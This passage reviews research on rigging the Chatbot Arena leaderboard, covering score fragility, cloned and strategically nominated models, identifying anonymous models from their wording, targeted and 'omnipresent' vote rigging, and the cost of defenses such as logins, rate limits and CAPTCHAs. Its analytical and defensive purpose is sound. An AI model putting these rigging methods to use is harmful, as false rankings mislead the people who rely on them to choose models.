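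Another approach is to remove the incentive to lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeler can get a model closer to their own preferences by misreporting them. A weaker version allows a small gain. The definition covers only one labeler misreporting while everyone else's data stays fixed, so it doesn't rule out gains for a group that misreports together.

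## How votes become a ranking, and why close ranks are fragile

A false vote on Chatbot Arena can change the ranking just by shifting one model's score relative to its neighbors' scores, whereas a false rating affects a model only after it passes the developer's filters and a round of training. The top scores are so close that chance alone can put models in the wrong order, and so can a fairly small number of one-sided votes.

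### From a battle to a score

In a battle, the user can keep chatting with both unnamed models before voting for one, calling a tie, or leaving without voting. After each vote, Arena picks two new models, even if the user stays in the same chat.

When Chatbot Arena opened in 2023, it used Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts both players' ratings after each game. It later switched to Bradley-Terry scores. Elo gives more weight to recent results, while a basic Bradley-Terry calculation weights all votes equally, regardless of age. Under that calculation, an old false vote keeps counting, though honest votes can dilute its effect.

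Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the formula that connects scores to battles:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their scores. A model with a 400-point lead should win 10 battles for every one it loses, or 91% of them. With a 100-point lead it should win 64%, and with a 5-point lead about 50.7%.

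The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable under the formula. At those scores, the total number of wins the formula predicts for each model across all its battles equals the number it actually won.

Suppose A and B have met 1,000 times and B leads by 520 to 480. If these are the only votes, B's score is about 14 points higher, and 41 more votes for A would put A ahead. The same 41 votes would be enough in a larger ranking if A and B had identical records against everyone else. Removing 41 of B's wins, or changing 21 of them into wins for A, would also put A ahead.

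A lead of 5 points is even easier to overturn. Over 1,000 battles, it means about 507 wins against 493, a margin of 14. Luck typically shifts that margin by about 32, so the weaker model will often come out ahead. The two models would have to meet about 19,000 times before the expected margin was twice the typical effect of luck.

### How close the top models are

Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its text leaderboard on November 22, with more than 9.2 million votes. The leader had 1,527 points and the runner-up 1,520. The third and fourth models both had 1,512, and the next six ranged from 1,507 to 1,501. By the formula, the leader should beat the second model 51% of the time and the tenth 54% of the time.

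Nine million votes are spread across the roughly 91,000 pairs that 427 models form, so each pair has only about 100 votes on average. Most of the evidence on how two models compare therefore comes from their battles with other models.

When a model's battles are fairly even, the 95% margin of error on its score is roughly 680 points divided by the square root of its number of votes. This gives about ±22 points at 1,000 votes, the minimum for joining the ranking, ±7 at 10,000 and ±2 at 100,000. Arena's published margins are similar. One version of the leaderboard lists ±10 for a leader with 4,273 votes and ±5 for a runner-up with 20,779. A model that has just reached the minimum could be 20 points too high or too low, while only 26 points separated first place from tenth in November.

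Arena shows this uncertainty by reporting a rank spread next to each model's raw rank, which allows no ties. The spread gives the best and worst ranks that the margins of error allow. In the same version of the leaderboard, the ninth-ranked model had almost 63,000 votes, and its spread still ran from 4th to 20th. But a single rank is easier to quote than a range, and a company has an obvious reason to quote it.

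Arena also gives more weight to battles that appear less often, so that new and retired models are treated fairly. Arena acknowledges that this widens the margins of error. The weighting presumably also gives a false vote more influence when the vote involves a model that rarely appears.

### Why a vote between B and C can move A

Suppose A, B and C have met 100 times in each pairing. A and B split their battles evenly, and each beats C by 60 to 40. A and B are therefore tied, about 70 points above C. Then 20 people vote for C over B. None of the new votes involve A, but when the site recalculates the scores, A is about 25 points ahead of B.

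A's lead over C also shrinks, from 70 points to 45. C now has an even record against B, as A does, which slightly weakens the evidence that A is better than C.

Votes between models B and C can change the order of two other models, A and D. If A has mostly faced C, and D has mostly faced B, a vote for C over B makes A's record look better and D's look worse. Min and colleagues point out that once there are enough votes, a new vote on any battle can influence any model's rank. Someone who wants to promote A can therefore help it by voting in battles where it doesn't appear.

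### Removing a handful of votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the votes that real rankings depend on most. They found that removing two of the 57,477 human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset, or 0.003%, was enough to change which model came first.

There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from a dataset of that size, and vastly more ways to remove 20, so nobody could try them all. Huang and colleagues take two closely ranked models and estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them. They remove the votes that contribute most and recalculate the ranking exactly, which confirms any change in order they report. But the estimates can miss a set of votes that would have changed the order, so a ranking that passes the test may still be fragile.

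Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, to much weaker models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it moved from second place to first, ahead of a newer version of the same model. Removing three votes was enough to change which model came fifth.

An upset like this has a large effect because the formula gives it a low probability. If a model has an 80% chance of winning a battle, a loss lowers its score about four times as much as a win raises it. The model in this case had been in more battles than any other in the dataset, so a lack of votes doesn't explain the result.

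| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
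| MT-bench (80 fixed questions) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench held up better because experts voted and the questions were designed to separate strong models from weak ones. It also compares only six models, so a near tie at the top is less likely. The basketball result suggests that crowdsourced opinion isn't the only cause of fragility, since NBA games have official scores. Replacing the human voters with an AI judge didn't make the rankings consistently more or less stable.

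These numbers measure how sensitive a ranking is, and don't show how many votes an attacker would need. Huang and colleagues say their finding doesn't require bad intentions. They used the whole dataset to choose which votes to remove, while removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. An attacker on Chatbot Arena can't remove other people's votes and has to outweigh them with new ones. In the 80% example, it would take about four extra wins against the same opponent to make up for one upset loss.

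The two votes may also have been honest. An AI judge found that they went against what a typical user would prefer, but people with unusual tastes can legitimately vote that way. The change in first place was between two versions of GPT-4 with almost the same score, so it would have made little difference to anyone choosing a model. It might have mattered more if the two models had come from rival companies.

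Huang and colleagues also tested rankings that take margins of error into account. Some of these still changed when the researchers removed a small share of the votes, and one model was no longer alone in first place. Margins of error account for random variation in the votes, but removing the votes that most affect a ranking shifts it much more than random variation would.

### The other models on the list

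A model's score depends on its opponents as well as its voters, so companies can influence the ranking by submitting models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the Borda count, an election method in which each voter ranks all the candidates. A candidate gets one point from a voter for every candidate that voter ranked below them, and the candidate with the most points wins.

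Siththaranjan and colleagues had earlier found that Bradley-Terry scores implicitly order candidates in the same way, by how often people prefer each one to the others on average. For example, when every pair of models meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of total wins.

Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and B ranks first because it wins 52 of their 100 battles. Now add C, which loses to A 70 to 30 and to B 60 to 40. A now has 118 wins and B has 112, so A ranks first, even though the votes between A and B haven't changed. Each further copy of C would add another 10 wins to A's lead.

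In elections, this tactic is called strategic nomination. Kiribati uses the Borda count for some elections, and Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found the tactic used there with some success.

To test it on language models, they used a public dataset of about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 55 models. For each target, they looked for the model whose copies would help it most, then added 10 copies, assuming these would have the same results as the original. The most successful target rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th, but gains of one to seven places were more typical. Models rose most when a cluster of rivals had slightly higher scores, because a small gain in points then moved them past several.

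Strategic nomination would be difficult to carry out on the live site. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try it there, for ethical reasons. Ten copies are a lot for a list of 55 models, and the same proportion for November's list of 427 would be about 78 copies. Arena lists only models that the public can use, so each copy would need a public release. Each would also need at least 1,000 votes. The harmonic reweighting that Fleisig and colleagues propose as a defense roughly halved the largest gain.

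Ordinary model releases can unintentionally have a similar effect. Fleisig and colleagues compared rankings with and without each family of models and found that including one family could move other models by up to four places. Part of this was probably chance, since removing the same number of battles at random also moved some models.

### Entering the same model twice

A company can also submit copies of the model it wants to promote. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each copy to an extra lottery ticket. Two identical models get different votes, so their scores usually differ, and the company benefits from the higher one. If 10 companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%.

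Strategic nomination and cloning exploit different weaknesses. In the example with A, B and C, copies of C can help A only because the formula describes these three models badly. A's and B's results against C imply that A should beat B about 61% of the time, but A actually wins 48%. Cloning works even when the formula is exactly right, as long as the number of votes is limited.

Hays and colleagues simulated cloning with scores from Arena's leaderboards on January 1, 2026, when the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. They treated the published scores as true and used the formula to generate new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The gains were larger on leaderboards with at most 30 votes per pair of models, such as the one for coding.

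Hays and colleagues propose that companies rank their own models before the voting, and that no model should score higher than one its company ranked above it. A company would have to pick its best clone in advance, which removes nearly all the benefit of having several. The rule can hurt an honest company that misjudges its own models, so they suggest ignoring the company's order once there are enough votes to tell two models apart.

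### Private tests before release

Companies don't have to publish every model they test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted 27 unreleased versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best one benefits from luck as well as from real differences between the versions.

Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, without telling the site, to show the role of luck. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect a difference in quality.

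Arena replied that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that one was better. This is true, but it also means that two copies of one model can appear several ranks apart. Arena also denied favoring large companies, saying that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for.

The two sides also disagree about how many points private testing is worth. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but in another they report about 50 points from testing 20. These figures are inconsistent, since testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes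 come in.

Arena's figure of 11 points is probably closer to the effect of luck alone, since it is roughly what the margin of error at 3,000 votes would produce. But in November 2026, exactly 11 points separated tenth place from third, so even by Arena's estimate, a company could gain several places for as long as the advantage lasted.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. *The Leaderboard Illusion* lists many authors who work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its main product.

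Meta's Llama 4 release led to a separate dispute over which version people had voted on. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customized to appeal to human voters. They added the publicly released version to the site and changed their policy. The ranking could mislead people about the model they could download even if every vote was honest.

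Under Arena's April 2026 policy, companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw those they don't want to release. If they release one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. The policy doesn't specify whether votes from the private test continue to count. Hays and colleagues argue that private testing gives no unfair advantage if the public score uses only new votes, because a version that ranked high by luck would have to do so again.

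## How targeted votes move a model up or down

Companies can influence their leaderboard rank through the models they submit, but anyone can try to influence it by voting. A targeted vote is cast to help or hurt a chosen model, regardless of the quality of the answers. The models' names are hidden during a battle, so an attacker first has to work out which model wrote an answer (de-anonymization). Researchers have studied both de-anonymization and targeted voting, almost entirely in simulations on past votes.

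In some cases, a few hundred votes can move a model up the ranking. This is the best-known claim from this work, but the papers behind it count votes in different ways, and an attacker may have to submit 50 or more prompts for every targeted vote.

### Recognizing a model by its words

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Yangsibo Huang, Milad Nasr and others, including members of the Chatbot Arena team, found that asking worked nearly every time on some models and never on others. The answer usually revealed only the model's family, such as Llama, not the version. Chatbot Arena also discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name.

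Word choice is a better clue. For each prompt, Huang, Nasr and colleagues collected 50 answers from the target and 50 from a mixture of other models, and counted how often each word appeared. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to weight each word by how strongly it points to the target. If the target writes "certainly" in half its answers and other models rarely do, the word gets a large weight. The sum of the word weights in a new answer determines the probability that the target wrote it.

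They tested this on 22 models with eight kinds of prompts, using 200 of each kind. On ordinary English prompts, the method was right 92% to 96% of the time for the seven models whose results they list in detail. Math problems and prompts in some other languages made the models easier to tell apart, and with the best prompts accuracy exceeded 95% for most models. Identifying models by the word count of their answers alone was right 67% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

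Choosing the prompt makes it much easier for an attacker on Chatbot Arena to identify which model wrote an answer. The attacker can collect each model's answers to that prompt in advance and compare new answers with them, whereas someone trying to identify the source of an unsigned text found online has to consider everything a model might write on any subject. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that collecting the models' answers costs at most $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for 200 prompts.

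Their tests used equal numbers of answers from the target and from other models, but any one model is rare on the site. If 129 models appear equally often, a given model takes part in about 16 of every 1,000 battles. A detector that is right 95% of the time would catch about 15 of these but also wrongly flag about 49 of the other 984. Roughly three out of four votes would go to the wrong model.

These mistakes weaken the attack only slightly, presumably because they are spread across many models and mostly cancel out. In the simulation, raising a low-ranked model by 50 places took 1,246 votes with a perfect detector and 1,383 with one that was 90% accurate. But the published counts seem to leave out the mistaken votes, since they come to only about one vote per 65 prompts. The site's operator would probably see several times the published number of votes from the attacker.

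Min and colleagues' attack uses every battle, so they needed to recognize both models in each one. They trained a classifier to identify which of 25 models wrote an answer, after removing some formatting marks so that it wouldn't rely too much on layout. On new prompts, its first guess was right 77% to 80% of the time, compared with 4% for random guessing. If its errors are independent, it would identify both models correctly in about 60% of battles. It also recognized 328 of 360 answers that they collected from three models through Chatbot Arena, though half of those answers were to prompts used in its training.

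Newer models may be harder to tell apart if developers train them on each other's answers. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could still recognize models trained to imitate another model, and even different adaptations of the same base model, but less reliably when they altered the wording and other surface features. *InterPol* (2026) presents a stronger identification method for text and reports that, in offline simulations, better identification can reduce the number of interactions an attacker needs.

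Image generators can also be identified from their output. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports distinguishing among 22 models with about 85% accuracy, using five sample images from each model for comparison. Generating the samples costs about $5.40 per target image. The paper calls this negligible for a large organization, and for a single image it is, but 18,000 battles with a new prompt each time would cost nearly $100,000.

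### Recognizing one's own model

A developer can recognize its own model much more easily than an outsider can. According to Huang, Nasr and colleagues, it can store everything the model writes through its paid interface and look for a match. It can also build in a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that readers don't notice but the developer can detect.

To recognize its model's answers, the developer can also calculate how likely the model was to write each word. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested this on three open models, treating each in turn as the attacker's own. They measured what share of an answer's words were among those the model was likely to write at that point. The method recognized 91% to 100% of the answers from the attacker's model and correctly rejected 87% to 90% of the others. The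 prompts came from Chatbot Arena visitors, so the attacker didn't need to choose them.

Anyone can make the same calculation for a model whose parameters are public. Fleisig and colleagues tried it on seven such models, using sets of 200 answers in which a quarter came from the target. For nearly all of the models, more than 80% of the highest-scoring answers were the target's. Thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) were often enough. For three proprietary GPT models, the researchers could only generate one answer of their own and measure how similar it looked, and the figure dropped to between 40% and 50%. An outsider who wants to target a proprietary model therefore probably needs to choose the prompt.

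### Targeted votes and interactions

Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated targeted voting using a record of 1,670,250 Chatbot Arena votes from 477,322 users. Their attacker submits a prompt and votes only if the detector finds the target. They assumed the detector was 95% accurate and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting each submitted prompt as one interaction whether or not a vote followed.

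| Model | Change in rank | Targeted votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 3rd | 2,367 | 144,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
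| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because the target appears in only about one battle in 65. To raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one place, each person in a group of 100 would have to submit 180 prompts, which they could do in a few evenings, and would cast only about three targeted votes. To take it from fifth to first, each would have to submit 2,060 prompts and would cast about 31 targeted votes.

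The number of votes needed to gain a place varies widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 322 votes to reach fourth place, another 2,045 to reach third, and then only 760 more to reach first. Reaching third probably took the most votes because the gap in score between third and fourth place was larger. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest instead that the third-place model was hard to pass because it already had 77,509 votes. A total that large makes a model's score hard to lower, but the attacker was adding wins for Claude, and another model's vote total shouldn't much affect how far those wins raise Claude's score.

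Huang, Nasr and colleagues also write that moving a high-ranked model up or down one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes, but in their own results, moving GPT-4o from third to fourth took 3,125. In the published abstract, they write that changing the leaderboard takes roughly a thousand votes if the site has no bot protection or other defenses.

An attacker who abandons 98% of battles might look suspicious, so Huang, Nasr and colleagues also tried voting at random or declaring ties whenever the target was absent. This made no clear difference to the number of interactions the attack needed. Min and colleagues did find a difference: after 20,000 battles, their targets had risen five places on average if the attacker abstained from the other battles, three if the attacker voted at random in them, and two if the attacker called them ties. Hiding the attack may therefore make it less effective,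 at least for some models.

### Why low-ranked models move more cheaply

On average, the low-ranked models in the simulation needed 30% as many votes as the high-ranked ones to move up a few places. Huang, Nasr and colleagues attribute this to the number of votes each model already had. The five lowest models had between 2,443 and 4,995 votes, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 47,703.

A weak model also gains more from each false win, because it would probably have lost that battle. Suppose a strong model has 40,000 votes and wins 75% of its battles, and a weak one has 2,500 votes and wins 20%. An attacker adds 300 wins to each. The strong model would have won about 225 of those battles anyway, but the weak one only about 60. If all the opponents are equally strong, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the strong model less than 2 extra points and the weak one about 82.

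The difference in places is much smaller than the difference in points because scores at the top are very close together. Scores at the bottom of the simulated ranking were presumably further apart. LLaMA-13B needed 381 votes to climb its first four places, about 95 per place, but only 923 more to climb the next 46, about 20 per place, probably because the scores there were closer together.

In voting simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, the number of rivals just above a model best predicted how far it could rise, as with strategic nomination. The easiest model to promote is therefore one with few votes, ranked just below many rivals.

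### Voting in every battle

Targeted voting wastes most of the attacker's prompts. To avoid this, Min and colleagues propose "omnipresent rigging", in which the attacker tries to use every battle. This is possible because a vote between two models can change the score of a third.

In each battle, the attacker's program can vote for either model, vote for a tie or not vote. It picks the option that most improves the target's score relative to the model ranked directly above it. The program can recalculate the ranking for each option if it has the full record of past votes, but has to estimate the effect if it has only the published scores.

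Min and colleagues tested this on a version of the Chatbot Arena data with about 1.7 million votes and 129 models. In the first test, they assumed the attacker could always identify both models. Six target models, ranked 92nd on average, rose about 10 places after 20,000 battles. Voting only when the target appeared raised them about four places, averaged across several versions of that strategy. After 50,000 battles, the gains were about 21 and 13 places, respectively.

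Omnipresent rigging raised the target model by five or six places even when the target never appeared in a battle. Votes from other people hardly weakened the attack, but identification failures weakened it more. When the attacker couldn't identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell from about 10 places to between four and six.

These results are hard to compare with those of Huang, Nasr and colleagues because the two papers use the word "vote" differently. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker enters as a vote, even when the attacker abstains. They note that this corresponds to what the other paper calls an interaction.

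When 129 models appear equally often, a target takes part in about 310 of 20,000 battles. An attacker who votes only for the target therefore casts about 310 real votes, while an omnipresent attacker may cast nearly 20,000. Omnipresent rigging more than doubles the gain from each prompt, but it can take over 60 times as many votes. Which attack is more efficient depends on whether it is harder to get prompts or votes past the site's defenses.

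In a more realistic test, the attacker had to identify the models with the 25-model classifier, on a simulated leaderboard with only those 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The four targets rose by about five places on average when the attacker knew the full voting record, and by about three when the attacker knew only the published scores. Min and colleagues say an attacker on the real site would have only the scores, so three places is the more relevant result. Voting only for the target gained just under two places, although that figure assumes perfect identification. The advantage of omnipresent rigging over this simpler strategy had shrunk to about one place.

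### Where "hundreds of votes" comes from

Min and colleagues write in their published abstract that their strategy can improve rankings with "only hundreds of new votes." But the smallest number of votes in their results tables is 5,000, which raised target models by an average of five places. A model just behind a rival could plausibly gain a place from a few hundred votes, and some of the simulated models may have done so. The tables don't show how often this happened or to which models.

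Later papers make a stronger claim. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) describes the result as a few hundred votes substantially boosting a model's rank. Huang, Shen and colleagues, who studied removing votes from rankings, write that a few hundred votes out of 1.7 million can significantly change which models are at the top.

The tabulated results give little support for that last version. Min and colleagues also tested 22 models, including many of the strongest at the time, and the two omnipresent strategies raised them by only about two places on average. None of the three models that started in the top five rose by more than one place. Some models ranked just below them rose further, such as an early version of GPT-4 Turbo that went from 12th to 5th under one of the strategies. Min and colleagues appear to have used 20,000 votes for this test, as in their first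 one.

The better evidence for "hundreds" of votes comes from Huang, Nasr and colleagues, whose attacker moved several top models by one place with between 322 and 696 votes. The attacker needed between 18,000 and 45,000 interactions to cast those votes for or against the target. Combining the low vote count from one paper with the larger gains from the other describes an attack that neither paper demonstrated.

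### When attackers cast a fixed share of the votes

Zhao and colleagues instead started from the attacker's share of all votes. They used 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes covering 64 models and assumed an attacker had cast 10% of them, about 5,500. Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th, Mistral-7b-instruct from 36th to 29th and Llama-2-13b-chat from 39th to 28th. Zhao and colleagues report the last gain as nine places, though the ranks they print are 11 apart. When the attacker's share was 1%, the effect was small, and one model fell two places.

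The study also measured the effect of indifferent voters by assigning random labels to 10% of the votes, the same share as in the attack. This moved two of the three models by five places, one up and the other down. A shift of four or five places on a leaderboard this small is therefore not strong evidence of an attack. The attacker's main advantage is control over the direction, since all three targets rose under attack.

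Ten percent of the votes is a large share for one model on a site with many models. Zhao and colleagues justify this figure by pointing out that new models appear more often. In October 2024, they used a script to send 100 queries to the live site and voted "tie" to avoid affecting the ranking. Two closely related models from the Yi-Lightning family, which came out two days later, produced 20% of the answers.

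Fleisig and colleagues used the same 100,000 votes as in their test of strategic nomination. They simulated an attacker who votes on random pairs of models, as in omnipresent rigging, and can add up to 10,000 votes. The largest rise was 20 places. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 extra votes, or 2% of the total. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move.

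Calculating the best vote in every battle is slow, so Fleisig and colleagues tried a simpler rule: vote for the target if it appears, and otherwise vote for the worse model. The largest gain fell to 15 places, but the rule worked better for models near the top, moving 15 of them into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. An attacker who can recognize only one model could use this rule, because judging which of two answers is worse doesn't require knowing which models wrote them. These results assume that the attacker always recognizes the target, which is probably optimistic for proprietary models, given the identification tests.

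Fleisig and colleagues varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size. The same percentage of false votes produced roughly the same gain at each size, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard.

Fleisig and colleagues put Arena's text leaderboard at more than 5 million votes. If the proportion holds, a gain of two or three places would take up to 100,000 votes, and the full 10% attack would take 500,000. This is a large extrapolation from a test that covered at most about 200,000 votes. The text leaderboard also has several times as many models. If their scores are closer together, the same gain in points would carry a model past more of them, so the estimate of 100,000 could be too high. Arena's more specialized leaderboards, such as those for code and search, are closer in size to the dataset, so 2,000 votes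 is a more reasonable estimate for them.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

A group can also raise a model's rank with honest votes. Fleisig and colleagues call this strategic prompting. Voters ask only about subjects on which their favorite does well, or write in a language it handles better than its rivals, and then vote for the better answer. They don't need to know which models they are comparing.

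This works because the ranking gives every vote the same weight, regardless of subject. Suppose model A beats model B in 40% of battles in English and 80% in Hungarian. With 950 battles in English and 50 in Hungarian, A wins 420 of 1,000 and ranks below B. If a group adds 500 battles in Hungarian, A wins 820 of 1,500 and ranks above B. Every vote is an accurate judgment of the answers, but the group has changed the mix of questions that the ranking is based on.

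Fleisig and colleagues simulated this by finding the language in which each model ranked highest and adding up to 10,000 battles in it. Some models rose 15 places, including Reka Core, which went from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian. Average ranks began to shift with as few as 500 added prompts. When they split the prompts by features such as creativity and mathematical content, models gained up to 14 places, so filtering only for unusual languages wouldn't be enough.

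The language results probably exaggerate the effect. Fleisig and colleagues considered any language with at least 20 battles, and 20 battles give 55 models less than one appearance each on average. A model can look strong in a language because it won one or two battles there by luck. The simulation then copied existing battles, which assumes that the luck would hold for thousands of new ones. Their own analysis found that models gained more when their best language had fewer battles, which supports this concern. The results by subject are more convincing if the subject categories contained more battles, because luck would then have less effect.

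When Fleisig and colleagues combined strategic prompting with adding 10 copies of a helpful rival model, the most successful target rose 45 places. This seems extreme, because only nine models rose more than 10 places under the combined attack.

Strategic prompting isn't clearly manipulation. If a Hungarian newspaper recommended Chatbot Arena, its readers would have the same effect on the ranking without intending to help anyone. The two cases differ in why people chose their prompts, which can't be determined from their votes. Researchers may also reuse the prompts to evaluate other models, so a biased set can still affect results after the ranking is no longer used.

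### Can a few hundred votes move a leaderboard?

A few hundred targeted votes can move a top model by one place, or a model at the very bottom by about four. These results come from a simulated leaderboard with 1.7 million votes and no working defenses. Casting those few hundred votes would take tens of thousands of prompts. A few hundred votes were not enough to move a model from fifth place to first, or even to push one with a long record from third to fourth.

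The text leaderboard has since grown to more than 9.2 million votes. If the number of interactions needed rises in proportion to the total votes, moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place, which took 18,000 interactions, would now take about 100,000. That is a lot of work to gain one place, but a company might consider it worthwhile if it put its model first.

Targeted votes can move a newly listed model much further. Suppose a model has just reached Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes and has won 60% of its battles against opponents that all have the same score. An extra 100 wins would raise its score by about 27 points, slightly more than the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. An attacker would need about 500 prompts to cast those votes if the model appeared in roughly one battle out of five, as each of the Yi-Lightning models did in the small test by Zhao and colleagues.

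The gain would shrink to about 3 points once the model had 10,000 honest votes. None of these papers simulated a launch, so this is a rough calculation, and it leaves out the site's defenses. But a company that wanted to advertise a high rank in the week of a release might only need the gain to last that week.

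## Leaderboard defenses and what is known of real attempts

The simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena mostly left out the defenses a live site would have. Some defenses make an attack more expensive, while others screen for false votes or reduce their effect on the ranking. Researchers have tested several defenses on past votes, but there seem to be no published tests on a live arena, so it is hard to tell whether the lack of confirmed attacks means the defenses work.

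### The price of an attack

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, gives a formula for what an attacker would have to spend:

cost = (accounts needed × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of the detector

An action is a prompt or a vote, whichever the site restricts. The number of accounts an attacker needs is the number of actions divided by the most that one account can make, rounded up. The detector, a program that recognizes the target model's answers, costs about $440 to build for a set of 200 prompts.

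Without any defenses, the attack costs about $440, because one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing. Chatbot Arena was never that exposed, and by January 2025 it already had bot protection, rate limits and a way of detecting malicious users. It was also adding logins and CAPTCHAs.

The table below applies the formula to the 18,000 prompts that moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to fourth in the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues. They don't give prices for accounts or CAPTCHAs, so the table uses assumed prices of $1 per account and 0.3 cents per solved CAPTCHA.

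| Defenses | Accounts needed | Detector cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 | about $440 |
| Login, with at most 100 prompts per account | 180 | $440 | $620 |
| The same, plus a CAPTCHA for every prompt | 180 | $440 | $674 |
| Login, with at most 20 prompts per account, plus CAPTCHAs | 900 | $440 | $1,394 |
| The same, with no prompt used twice | 900 | $39,600 | $40,554 |

On these assumptions, only the last defense would make much difference to a company with a marketing budget.

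### Logins, limits and CAPTCHAs

Requiring a login makes accounts more expensive for an attacker if the site ties each account to something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a phone number. At $10 per account, the 900 accounts in the table would cost $9,000 instead of $900. Most honest users pay nothing because they already have an email address or a phone. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous, which could change what the ranking measures.

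Requiring logins does much less to stop a group of real people, who already have accounts. A hundred people could split the 18,000 prompts among themselves without buying any accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues accept that a site can hardly stop an attacker who hires many people to vote, so they aim only to make the attack more expensive.

A rate limit forces the attacker to use more accounts or take longer. If each account can submit 20 prompts a day, 100 accounts need nine days to submit 18,000. A newly listed model is harder to protect. If it has only 1,000 votes, the rough calculation suggests that about 500 prompts might be enough to gain many places at the top. Four accounts could submit them within a week.

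Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, for example on the median user's activity. The average user in their data had cast only 3.5 votes, and a few heavy voters probably pulled that average up, so a limit at the median could be very low. It would turn away many of the site's most active honest voters.

CAPTCHAs add little to the cost of an attack because automated services solve them cheaply. Solving 18,000 by hand, at five seconds each, would take 25 hours, or 15 minutes per person for a group of 100. If the site requires a CAPTCHA only for voting, the attacker has far fewer to solve, since they vote in only a small share of battles. CAPTCHAs might also drive away honest visitors who came to ask one question.

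### Unique prompts

An attacker with 200 prompts has to use each one about 90 times to reach 18,000. Rejecting repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, would force the attacker to use a new prompt and a new detector each time. At $2.20 each, 18,000 detectors would cost $39,600. Huang, Nasr and colleagues call this defense potentially more effective than CAPTCHAs.

The figure is probably too high for an attacker with one target. It is based on an attacker who collects 50 answers to each prompt from each of 30 models, or 1,500 answers per prompt. But Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested a detector trained on only 100 answers. At the highest price they assumed, 100 answers cost about 26 cents, so 18,000 detectors would cost about $4,600.

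An attacker may not need a new detector for every prompt either. The classifier that Min and colleagues trained on 25 models works on new prompts, and so does their attack. They trained the classifier on 4,000 answers per model. Repeating this would cost roughly $260 in total for the answers, at the same price and length, and take a few hours on two high-end graphics processors. The classifier is less accurate than a detector built for a single prompt, but an attacker can use it on any number of prompts.

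Requiring unique prompts would not stop a company from promoting its own model, because the company can recognize its model's responses to any prompt. The rule would mostly hinder outsiders, who may have less to gain.

Honest users also send the same prompts. A site that rejected every repeated greeting or popular riddle would lose sincere votes, and an attacker could try to get past the filter by changing a few words.

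### Testing a voter's record

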